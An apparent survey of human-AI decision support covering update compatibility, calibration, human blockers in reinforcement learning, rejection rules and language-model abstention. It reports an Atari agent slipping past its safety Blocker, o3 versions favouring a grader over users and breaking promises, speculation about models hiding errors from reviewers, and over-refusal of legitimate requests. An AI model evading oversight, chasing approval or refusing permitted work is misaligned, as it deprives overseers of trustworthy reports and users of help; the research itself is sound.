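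In the clinic example, an update that improves the model can make the clinic less accurate. Suppose the doctor has learned to follow the model on types A and C and to decide type B alone, which gives 88.0% accuracy. An update then raises the model's accuracy on type B from 60% to 97% and lowers it on type A from 95% to 90%. The model's overall accuracy rises from 80.5% to 88.6%, but the clinic's falls to 85.0% and stays there until the doctor notices that the model is now more accurate than the doctor on type B.

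Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. To raise it, they add a penalty for new errors to the training loss ℓ:

$$\text{loss}=\ell(f_{\text{new}}(x),y)+w\;\mathbb{1}[f_{\text{old}}(x)=y]\;\ell(f_{\text{new}}(x),y)$$

The second term applies only to cases that the old model got right, so a mistake there adds 1 + w times as much to the loss as a mistake elsewhere. A larger w protects more of what users have learned and leaves the new model less freedom to improve. Two alternative penalties, which trained the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, worked less well because the old model was less accurate and its confidence less reliable.

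The user study was a game in which paid online workers sorted objects into defective and not defective with help from an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so the only thing workers could learn was which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could instead have the correct answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Accepting every answer would also have earned nothing on average, since 0.8 × 4 equals 0.2 × 16.

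Halfway through the 150 rounds, most workers received an update that made Marvin 85% accurate. When the update introduced no new errors, the workers earned more. When it made Marvin fail on different objects, they did worse than they would have without the update, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. Marvin's mistakes followed a simple rule that people could discover in a few dozen rounds. Real models' mistakes are rarely so simple, so an update may make less of their users' knowledge obsolete.

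Ordinary retraining causes a lot of this disruption. The researchers trained classifiers for reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths on 200 examples and then again on 5,000. The retrained models were more accurate overall, but they got right only 40% to 76% of the cases that the earlier models had got right. With the penalty, compatibility could at first rise with little loss of accuracy, and only high compatibility required a substantial loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailored the penalty to each user, with gains that varied widely between users.

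### Fitting the model's confidence to its reader

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews a 2022 study which found that people could decide more accurately when a model overstated its confidence than when its confidence was calibrated. Overstatement makes people follow the model's wrong answers more often as well as its right ones, so it can help only where they trust the model too little.

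Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found a deeper difficulty, which concerns how the model's confidence combines with the user's own. Suppose that the clinic's doctor forms a low or high suspicion of cancer before seeing the model's estimate, which is either 40% or 60%. Here are 200 invented lesions:

| Doctor's suspicion | Model's estimate | Lesions | Malignant |
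|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| High | 40% | 50 | 35 (70%) |
| Low | 60% | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| High | 60% | 50 | 20 (40%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 100 lesions it scored at 40% are malignant, as are 60 of the 100 it scored at 60%. The doctor's suspicion is also a fair guide, with 45% of lesions malignant when it is low and 55% when it is high. But when the model's score and the doctor's suspicion are both high, most of the lesions are benign, perhaps because some harmless growths have features that raise both. The best policy calls a lesion malignant when exactly one of the two is high and benign otherwise, which gets 150 of the 200 right.

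A sensible doctor will not find that policy, because a doctor who is highly suspicious of a lesion and calls it malignant when the model gives 40% will also do so when it gives 60%. The best result this doctor can get is 140. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that such cases exist even when the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is sound on average.

Their remedy is human alignment. Write h for the person's confidence that a lesion is malignant and b for the model's. The two are aligned if

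$$P(\text{malignant}\mid h,b)\le P(\text{malignant}\mid h',b')\quad\text{whenever } h\le h' \text{ and } b\le b'$$

Alignment means that when the human or the model is more suspicious of a lesion and the other is no less so, the lesion is at least as likely to be malignant. If alignment holds, an optimal policy exists that never becomes less likely to treat a lesion as malignant when either confidence rises and the other does not fall. If alignment fails slightly, the best policy of this kind is only slightly worse than the best possible one.

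Developers can achieve alignment by calibrating the model separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the model's estimates would be 10% and 80% when the doctor's suspicion is low, and 70% and 40% when it is high. A doctor who then calls every lesion above 50% malignant classifies all 150 correctly. This method requires the doctor to record a suspicion before seeing the model's estimate, and the developer to have many past cases with such records.

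The first evidence came from other researchers' data on 471 people who had judged paintings, sarcasm, incomes and photographs of cities with an AI's advice. They did better with the advice than without it on all four tasks, but they beat the AI only on the city photographs, where alignment was closest. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this is weak support.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, then ran an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a randomly drawn card was red or black, and could revise the guess after seeing a perfectly calibrated AI's confidence. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. Among participants whose first guess was not the best one, those in better-aligned groups ended on the best guess at least 15 percentage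 points more often. Because these groups had also seen different cards, the researchers ran a cleaner test in which they recalibrated the AI's confidence for the worst-aligned group without changing the cards. The largest violation of alignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, but people reached the best guess only about 2 percentage points more often.

Alignment may also help people learn when to trust a model. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, measured learning by regret, the payoff a learner loses over T cases by not yet knowing the best policy. If a person has 4 levels of confidence and the model has 100, the learner may have to find the right decision for 400 combinations. Regret can then grow at least in proportion to √(400T). With perfect alignment, the learner has to find only four cut-offs, one for each level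 of the person's own confidence, and regret grows no faster than √(4T log T). On data from two studies of people, an algorithm that assumed alignment had lower regret than one that didn't, even when alignment was imperfect. The theory assumes that the person learns the true answer after every case, but many reviewers never do.

People weigh a model's answer against their own confidence. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of prior confidence lowered the odds that a participant would adopt conflicting AI advice by about 42%. Participants reached only 49.8% accuracy after seeing the AI's answers, although they knew it had been right about 76% of the time.

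### Blocking dangerous actions during learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error with rewards. An agent normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, which is unacceptable if the mistake could hurt someone. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, put a person between the agent and its environment. The person saw each action the agent was about to take and replaced any dangerous one with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty each time. After about four and a half hours, the researchers used the record of the person's decisions to train a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate them, and it took over for the rest of the training.

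They tested this on three Atari games, with Saunders and Sastry as the overseers. They barred the agent from moving its paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Without oversight, agents did these things more than 10,000 times in each game. With oversight by the person and then the Blocker, agents never did them in Pong or Space Invaders, and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

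Agents that received large penalties for forbidden actions, but were not blocked from taking them, never stopped completely. In Pong, this happened because neural networks forget, so continued training kept weakening what the agent had learned about the danger. A Blocker therefore has to remain in place after the agent seems safe.

An agent playing Road Runner learned to get past its overseer. Dying at the right moment let it replay the first level and collect more points. An early Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames, until the agent found that it could wait to be killed in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker didn't recognise the danger. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labelling mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

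The amount of human time is the main obstacle to using this method more widely. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$\text{time}=\text{seconds per observation}\times\frac{\text{all observations}}{\text{dangerous observations}}\times\text{dangerous examples needed}$$

For Pong, this is 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, a little over four hours. But 166 is low because the untrained agent often tried the forbidden move. An agent that already avoided it most of the time would try it about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. A person must therefore watch a safer agent for longer to collect enough examples of danger. For the game Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers estimated at least a year. In all three tests, changing the action at the last moment could avert the danger, which is not true of many real accidents.

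They suggested using agents that seek out dangers early, and calling the person only when the agent nears a danger or something unfamiliar. The second idea shifts the problem to whatever decides when to call, which must never miss a new danger. Robotics research has since used human takeovers as training data, but *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that these systems generally still rely on an operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and correct it. The paper describes a learned agent that does these tasks, with a person able to take control as a last resort.

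### Training on the reviewer's approval

The labelling mistakes in Road Runner became gaps in the Blocker's protection. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots towards the answers people prefer, can build a reviewer's mistakes into the model on a larger scale. A wrong answer that the reviewer would accept earns the same reward as a right one, so training does not remove errors the reviewer cannot see and may make them more common.

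A model may also learn to pursue the approval itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 language model from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often, even when this meant breaking a promise.

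The grader in that experiment was an automated program, the run included no safety training, and the trend was weaker on some tasks than on others. The same pressure could apply when the grader is a person. A model that has learned what its reviewers approve of could make its remaining mistakes where they are least likely to object, and their approval would then be poor evidence that an answer is right.

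## Learning to reject: abstaining at a fixed cost

A model that declines its most doubtful cases leaves a person fewer answers to check. In rejection, the older and simpler form of abstention, the designer sets the same penalty for declining any case.

### Chow's rule

The rule comes from early work on machines that read printed characters, some of them spoiled by worn printing or electrical noise. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. The usual modern version sets the cost at 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and c for a rejection.

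Let p(x) be the probability of the likeliest class for case x. Answering with that class is wrong with probability 1 − p(x), so this is also its average cost, and any other class would cost more. Rejecting always costs c. Answering is therefore the better choice when 1 − p(x) ≤ c, which gives Chow's rule:

$$\text{answer when } p(x)\ge 1-c,\quad\text{otherwise reject}$$

With c = 0.2, one error is as bad as five rejections, and the model answers only when it estimates at least an 80% chance of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the model only has to determine which side of the threshold a case falls on, so probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) notes that with two classes, rejecting is useful only if c is below 0.5, because a random guess is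 wrong only half the time.

### The clinic at a cost of 0.42

Suppose the skin-lesion clinic sets c at 0.42, so that its model answers when it is at least 58% confident. It answers type A, at 95%, and type B, at 60%, and rejects type C, at 55%. Its coverage, the share of cases it answers itself, is 90%. Its accuracy on those cases is

$$\frac{0.60\times0.95+0.30\times0.60}{0.90}=\frac{0.75}{0.90}=83.3\%$$

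This is higher than 80.5%, but the doctor now has to diagnose the 200 rejected lesions and gets only half of them right. The accuracy of the whole system is therefore 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.50, or 80.0%. Out of 2,000 patients, 400 get a wrong diagnosis, ten more than if the model had answered everything.

By the rule's own accounting, rejection paid off. The expected cost per lesion fell from 0.195 to 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.42 = 0.192. The fault lies in the price, which assumes that a rejected lesion costs 0.42 when the doctor is wrong on half of type C. Other prices give very different results:

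| Cost c | Model rejects | Coverage | Accuracy on answered cases | Accuracy with the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 or more | Nothing | 100% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| 0.40 to just under 0.45 | Type C | 90% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| 0.05 to just under 0.40 | Types B and C | 60% | 95.0% | 87.5% |
| Below 0.05 | Everything | 0% | – | 84.5% |

Rejection can therefore work well, as the third row shows, but accuracy on the answered cases is a poor measure of whether it does. Punzi and colleagues warn that experts may struggle with the same cases as the model, and say that nobody has thoroughly studied how much rejection helps people in practice.

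### Ambiguous cases and novel cases

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons for a model to abstain. The case may be ambiguous, meaning the model cannot reliably tell which class it belongs to, or it may be novel, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data.

Two patients with different medical histories may have moles that look the same in photographs, though one is malignant and the other benign. These cases are ambiguous to a model that sees only photographs. It can at best learn how often such moles are malignant, and more photographs won't help. More data is also little use when the model is too simple, for instance when it draws a straight line between classes separated by a curved boundary. A doctor who can ask about a patient's medical history may be able to settle the diagnosis, but Chow's rule doesn't take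 this into account.

Suppose the training photographs included no melanomas without pigment, and a patient arrives with one. It is pink and smooth, like many harmless bumps in the training data, and the model calls it benign with 97% confidence. Chow's rule accepts the answer. Broken sensors, images altered to fool the model and gradual changes in the incoming cases can also cause confident errors that the rule accepts.

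Catching novel cases requires comparing them with the training data, often using a separate program that screens each case before it reaches the model. This filter can be added to any existing model, but it has no information about where the model makes mistakes, so it is little help with ambiguous cases. More training data does help with novelty, since a kind of lesion stops being novel once the training set contains enough examples of it.

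### Setting a coverage or an error rate

Designers who cannot name a cost can state what they want from the model directly. This approach is called selective classification. Let s(x) be 1 when the model answers and 0 when it abstains. With ℓ again counting errors,

$$\text{coverage}=E[s(x)]\qquad\qquad \text{selective error}=\frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,s(x)]}{E[s(x)]}$$

E is the average over all cases, so selective error is the error rate on the cases the model answers. At c = 0.42, the clinic's model has a coverage of 90% and a selective error of 16.7%. A designer can minimize selective error at a required coverage, or maximize coverage at a permitted selective error.

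Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both requests lead to the same kind of rule as a fixed cost. The model gives its best answer when the chance of error is below a threshold, abstains when it is above, and may choose at random between the two when it is exactly at the threshold. This rule is optimal because if the model answered a riskier case and rejected a safer one, swapping them would lower the error without changing the coverage. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) reached the same conclusion for a cap on the share of rejected cases.

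Suppose the clinic allows the model a selective error of 10%. If the model answers only type A lesions, its selective error is 5% and its coverage is 60%, so it can answer more. If it also answers a randomly chosen third of type B lesions, its coverage rises to 70%. Its errors on type A then make up 3% of all lesions and its errors on type B make up 4%, so its selective error is 7/70, or 10%. This policy follows Chow's rule at c = 0.40, where answering and rejecting a type B lesion have the same expected loss.

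The 40% threshold is far above the 10% target because the target applies only to the average. Some patients with type B lesions get an answer with a 40% chance of being wrong, even though the system's reported error rate of 10% is accurate.

### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

In practice, the true probabilities are unknown, so the designer has to set the threshold from a sample. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a method that works with any trained classifier and any confidence score. The designer chooses the highest acceptable selective error, r\*, and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails, and provides m labelled cases that were not used to train the classifier.

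1. Sort the labelled cases by the model's confidence.
2. Set a trial threshold at the confidence of the middle case, and count the n cases at or above it and the e errors among them.
3. Calculate b, an upper limit on the true error rate above that threshold.
4. If b is below r\*, try a lower threshold, so that the model answers more cases. Otherwise, try a higher one.
5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time, for k rounds, where k is log₂ m rounded up. Report the final threshold with its limit.

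The limit in step 3 is the value of b that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{k}$$

The left side is the chance of seeing e errors or fewer in n cases if the true error rate were b. The method raises b until seeing so few errors would be very unlikely. It divides δ by k because it tests k thresholds, and each test is another chance to be misled by a lucky sample.

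The guarantee needs a lot of data. Suppose the clinic labels 2,000 lesions and sets δ at 0.001, which makes k equal to 11. To guarantee an error rate below 1%, the clinic would need at least 926 answered lesions with no errors. The model makes errors on 60 of the clinic's 1,200 type A lesions, or 5%, but the method can guarantee only a rate just under 8%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on standard sets of photographs, using the highest class score as the confidence and the same δ. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, their network was 93.5% accurate. With an error limit of 1%, it answered 79% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. Coverage was much lower on harder tasks. Their network for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, answered only 21% of images with a limit of 2%. In every reported test, the error on new images stayed within the calculated limit.

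The method is still in use, although these networks are long out of date. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses it to decide when to accept a model's identification of a molecule from its mass spectrum. *LEC* (2025) offers a guarantee that holds on average over the random choice of labelled cases, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv's holds for the particular threshold the designer obtains, except with probability δ.

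### Adding a rejector afterwards or training it jointly

A confidence threshold can be applied to an existing model, but Cortes and colleagues argued that it is generally not the best rule unless the model is the best possible classifier. An example like theirs shows why. Suppose a simple model scores each mole's darkness from 0 to 10 and calls everything above 6 malignant. Its confidence is the distance from 6. It is most confident about scores below 2, but these come from overexposed photographs, where half the moles are malignant. The model is right about all the others.

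The ideal rejector would reject every mole that scores below 2. But a mole that scores 1 is five points from the boundary, so the model is more confident about it than about a mole that scores 9. A confidence threshold high enough to reject the overexposed photographs would also reject every other mole.

They therefore trained two functions together: a predictor h(x), whose sign gives the class y = ±1, and a separate rejector r(x), which rejects when it is zero or less. The loss they wanted to minimise is

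$$\mathbb{1}[y\,h(x)\le 0]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)>0]+c\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)\le 0]$$

A wrong answer costs 1 if the rejector lets it through, and a rejection costs c. For training, they used this surrogate:

$$\max\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(x)-y\,h(x)\big),\;\; c\Big(1-\frac{r(x)}{1-2c}\Big),\;\; 0\right)$$

The first term grows when the rejector accepts a case that the predictor gets wrong, and the second grows when the rejector rejects a case. The surrogate is consistent, which means that minimising it perfectly also gives the best possible decisions. If training doesn't reach the minimum, the excess true loss is at most 1/((1 − c)(1 − 2c)) times the excess surrogate loss. At c = 0.42 that factor is about 11, so the guarantee is weak when rejection costs nearly as much as guessing. In experiments, the paper's algorithms did better than the best earlier method based on confidence.

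Recent theory has narrowed the gap between the two approaches. Consistency guarantees originally assumed that training could choose any function, as *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) explains, but a real model can represent only some functions. In *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, Mao (2025) proved guarantees that account for this limit and extend to more than two classes. These guarantees cover both joint training and a two-stage method, which trains the predictor in the ordinary way and then fits a rejector to it. The two-stage method performed well on three standard image datasets.

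A drawback of joint training is that the predictor learns only from the cases that the rejector accepts. For models that predict a number, *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* examines the two-stage alternative of training the predictor on every case and adding the rejector afterwards. Joint training makes most sense when the model is too simple to estimate its own errors well. The two-stage method is easier to justify for a large pretrained network.

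*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real models with ideal versions that reject their wrong answers first. The clinic's model is right on 80.5% of lesions, so at 90% coverage its ideal version would be right on 80.5/90, or 89.4%, of the lesions it classifies. The actual figure is 83.3%. Rabanser and Papernot trace such gaps to noise in the cases themselves, limits of the model, poor ranking of cases by confidence, small samples, and flaws in training or changes in the data. The clinic's model already ranks the three types correctly, so only better information about individual lesions could close its gap.

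### When the stated confidence is wrong

Chow's rule assumes that p(x) is the true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class. With separate thresholds, a clinic whose model was overconfident only about benign lesions could require more confidence for that diagnosis alone.

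If the designer sets a coverage, errors in confidence that don't change the order of cases are harmless. Suppose the clinic's model reported 99%, 80% and 75% confidence on the three types when its accuracy was still 95%, 60% and 55%. Under Chow's rule at c = 0.42, it would now answer every case. A designer who required 90% coverage would still get the right threshold, because the order of the types is unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot found that standard recalibration does little to improve selective classification because it rescales confidence without reordering cases.

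A change in the data is more serious. If a new camera cut the model's accuracy on type A from 95% to 80% while its confidence stayed at 95%, its errors there would rise from 60 to 240. The model would still answer 90% of lesions, so the doctor would see no more of them than before. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee would not apply, because it assumes new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones.

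The usual response is to label new cases regularly and reset the threshold, and to add a filter for novel images. Rabanser and Papernot also recommend adapting the model to the new conditions. These measures limit the damage, but a clinic that relies on new labels will find the problem only after some patients have been misdiagnosed.

### Unequal gains between groups

Abstention can also raise average accuracy while leaving some people worse off. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which a model could learn a misleading shortcut. For example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients without one, who may not yet have been diagnosed or treated.

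Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. On a task about the relationship between two sentences, accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 65% to 75% when coverage fell from 100% to 50%, but accuracy on the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. On a task about hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell. For that group, the models were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

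Abstaining can lower a model's accuracy on the cases it still decides. For example, in a group of 100 patients, a model might be confidently wrong about 40, unsure but wrong about 20, unsure but right about 25, and confidently right about 15. Its accuracy is 40%. If it abstains whenever it is unsure, it is right on 15 of the remaining 55, or 27%. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions of confidence, abstaining more often steadily raises accuracy on a group if the model starts above 50% on that group, and steadily lowers it if the model starts below.

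Their remedy is to make accuracy more equal across groups before adding abstention, by training models to minimise the error of the worst-performing group. Abstention then improved every group's accuracy, although small gaps remained on two datasets. The method needs group labels during training, which designers often lack. Without this training, abstention still helped the worst group on the sentence task, so switching it off would have narrowed the gap by making everyone's answers less accurate. On the hair-colour task, abstention made the worst group's answers less accurate.

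Jones and colleagues measured only the answers the models gave. In a hybrid system, the effect on each group also depends on how well people handle that group's rejected cases.

### When nobody knows the cost

Geifman and El-Yaniv ask what cost to assign when an autopilot hands control back to the driver. Franc and colleagues note that errors and rejections may not share a unit, as when errors are measured in lives lost and rejections in minutes lost. Setting a coverage or an error rate instead avoids having to choose a cost.

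A designer can also limit each kind of error separately. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) lets the designer require, say, that the model miss at most 2% of malignant lesions and wrongly flag at most 10% of benign ones. The method learns one region of cases that could be malignant and another of cases that could be benign, each large enough to meet its limit. The model abstains where the regions overlap, and training minimizes the overlap.

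They also found that unnecessary abstention shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of labelled cases and d measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. Halving it therefore takes about four times as many labels, and no method can do much better in the worst case.

A coverage target still implies a rejection cost. By requiring 90% coverage, the clinic acts as if c were between 0.40 and 0.45, meaning that about two and a half rejections are as bad as one wrong diagnosis. If the clinic would not accept that ratio when stated openly, its coverage target is too high.

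No single cost is right for every lesion, either. If only mistakes count, the cost of handing a lesion to the doctor is the doctor's error rate, which is 0.10 on type A, 0.15 on type B and 0.50 on type C. Because the model is least confident about type C, any threshold that rejects type B also rejects type C, so the clinic can reach 87.5% accuracy but not the 88.0% of the best assignment. If the doctor had time for only 10% of lesions, rejection would send the doctor only type C lesions, whereas deferral would send only type B.

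## Language models that say they do not know

The rejection rules above suit a classifier, which gives a probability for each of a few classes. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes free text in reply to questions with countless possible answers. When it has no good answer, it often writes a plausible false one, called a hallucination, which the reader then has to catch. Storchan (2026) argues in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations* that human checking cannot keep up as models make more factual claims in longer pieces of work. The equivalent of rejection for a language model is to say that it does not know.

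### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Some hallucination starts in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, cause errors even if the training text contains no mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

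Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but the usual grading rewards guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model's best guess is right with probability p, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

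OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns below show scores calculated from the published percentages, with a penalty for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
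| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

o4-mini is slightly ahead on plain accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. With either penalty it falls far behind, and both models score below 0, which is what a model that declines every question would get.

Kalai and colleagues proved their argument about expected scores, but they did not test their further claim that hallucinations persist because of leaderboards, which is a theory about how companies respond to incentives. OpenAI released a model that declined half of these questions despite the leaderboards, so the incentive is not the only factor.

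### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state a confidence target, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer that is right with probability p then has an average score of

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p(1-t)-(1-p)\,t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

Since 1 − t is positive, answering beats declining exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 0.75, which is a slip.)

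This scoring rule is Chow's rule on another scale. Multiplying every score by 1 − t and then adding t gives 1 for a right answer, t for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. The losses from a perfect score are then 0, 1 − t and 1, so the fixed cost of rejection c equals 1 − t. The skin-lesion clinic's cost of 0.42 corresponds to a target t of 0.58 and a penalty of about 1.4 points for a wrong answer. Its model would gain an average of 0.05 points per answer on type B lesions, where it is right 60% of the time, and lose an average of 0.07 on type C, where it is right 55% of the time.

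Exams have long penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question itself, and doing so in the mainstream benchmarks that companies already compete on. When the penalty is hidden, whether a bold or a cautious model scores higher depends on what the penalty is. When it is stated, the best policy at any confidence target t is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds t.

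Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The models declined more SimpleQA questions as the stated penalty for wrong answers rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher.

Declining more often is also weak evidence that a model is following the target. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a target of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models declined slightly less at the higher target.

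Moon then made the task easier by stating the probability that a candidate answer was right, so the models only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the target. The SimpleQA results show that larger models respond more, but a benchmark that reports only how often a model declines cannot show whether the model is responding to the stakes or to the wording.

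### Training a model to decline

The simplest way to teach a language model to say it does not know is fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. Developers collect questions that the model gets wrong, pair them with "I don't know", and train the model on them along with questions it gets right. The examples set a single level of caution, and they go out of date when the model learns more.

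Reinforcement learning can instead give the highest reward for a right answer, a lower one for declining and the lowest for a wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses rewards of 1 − τ for a right answer, 0 for declining and −τ for a wrong answer, where τ is the requested confidence. At τ = 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward for giving it is p − τ, which is the confidence-target score multiplied by 1 − t.

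A model trained with a fixed penalty learns one threshold for every use. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) therefore trains a model to follow whatever confidence target it receives. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) varies the reward for declining between 0.2 and 0.8 and states the value in one sentence of the prompt.

Such training can teach a model to decline every question, a collapse that Moon notes in earlier work. This may happen because a model that is right on 30% of its training questions loses an average of 0.55 points per answer at τ = 0.85. It can therefore raise its score immediately by never answering, before it has learned which 30% it gets right. A model that Moon trained on two stated targets did not follow other targets consistently. Training on four targets worked better, but the model still failed a test that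 Moon had set in advance.

The alternative is to leave the model unchanged, estimate in a second step the chance that each answer is right, and abstain when that estimate falls below a threshold, as with a classifier. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, or the related conformal methods, can again guarantee an error rate, but only on questions like the labelled ones used to set the threshold. This is a serious limit when users can ask anything. Moon set such a threshold using one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another. At a target of 0.75, it did worse than telling the models that they could abstain.

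### Three reasons to decline, and when to ask instead

A model may decline to answer because it is unlikely to be right, because the question has no answer as asked, or because the developer forbids the answer on safety grounds. More training or a web search may help when the model is unlikely to be right. If the question has no answer, for instance because it asks about an event that never happened, no change to the model can supply one, and the useful reply points out the mistake. A safety refusal does not indicate what the model could have answered.

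*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* shows how easily the first two are confused. It uses AbstentionBench, which combines 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. The trained model gave the same "I don't know" to questions without an answer and to mathematics problems that were too hard for it. A user who receives that reply cannot tell whether to consult a better source or rewrite the question.

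Safety refusals follow different rules. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has separate classifiers that block high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research, and another Claude model answers the blocked requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. The drop comes from changes to the safeguards, so it isn't evidence that the model's knowledge improved. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated less than Sonnet 4.6 but refused more legitimate cybersecurity requests.

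Published rates also depend on what counts as declining to answer. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), a reply that expresses doubt but still commits to an answer counts as an answer. The grading instructions in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) accept expressions of high uncertainty as abstentions, so the same hedged reply could count as an answer in the first paper and an abstention in the second.

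When a question is ambiguous, the model can ask the user what they meant. Suppose a question has two equally likely readings, and the model is right 95% of the time if it picks the intended one and always wrong otherwise. Without asking, it has a 47.5% chance of being right. At a target of 0.75, answering immediately scores −1.1 on average and declining scores 0. Asking first scores 0.8 on average, minus a penalty for interrupting the user. Asking is therefore better than declining unless the user minds the question almost as much as they value a right answer. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asking for clarification is preferable to giving confident information that may be wrong. A benchmark that marks responses only right or wrong would give the clarifying question zero.

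### How often current models decline

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, run by the company Artificial Analysis. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a confidence target of 0.5. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all replies that were not right. This rate is easy to misread, because a model that is right on 90% of questions and wrong on the other 10% has a hallucination rate of 100%.

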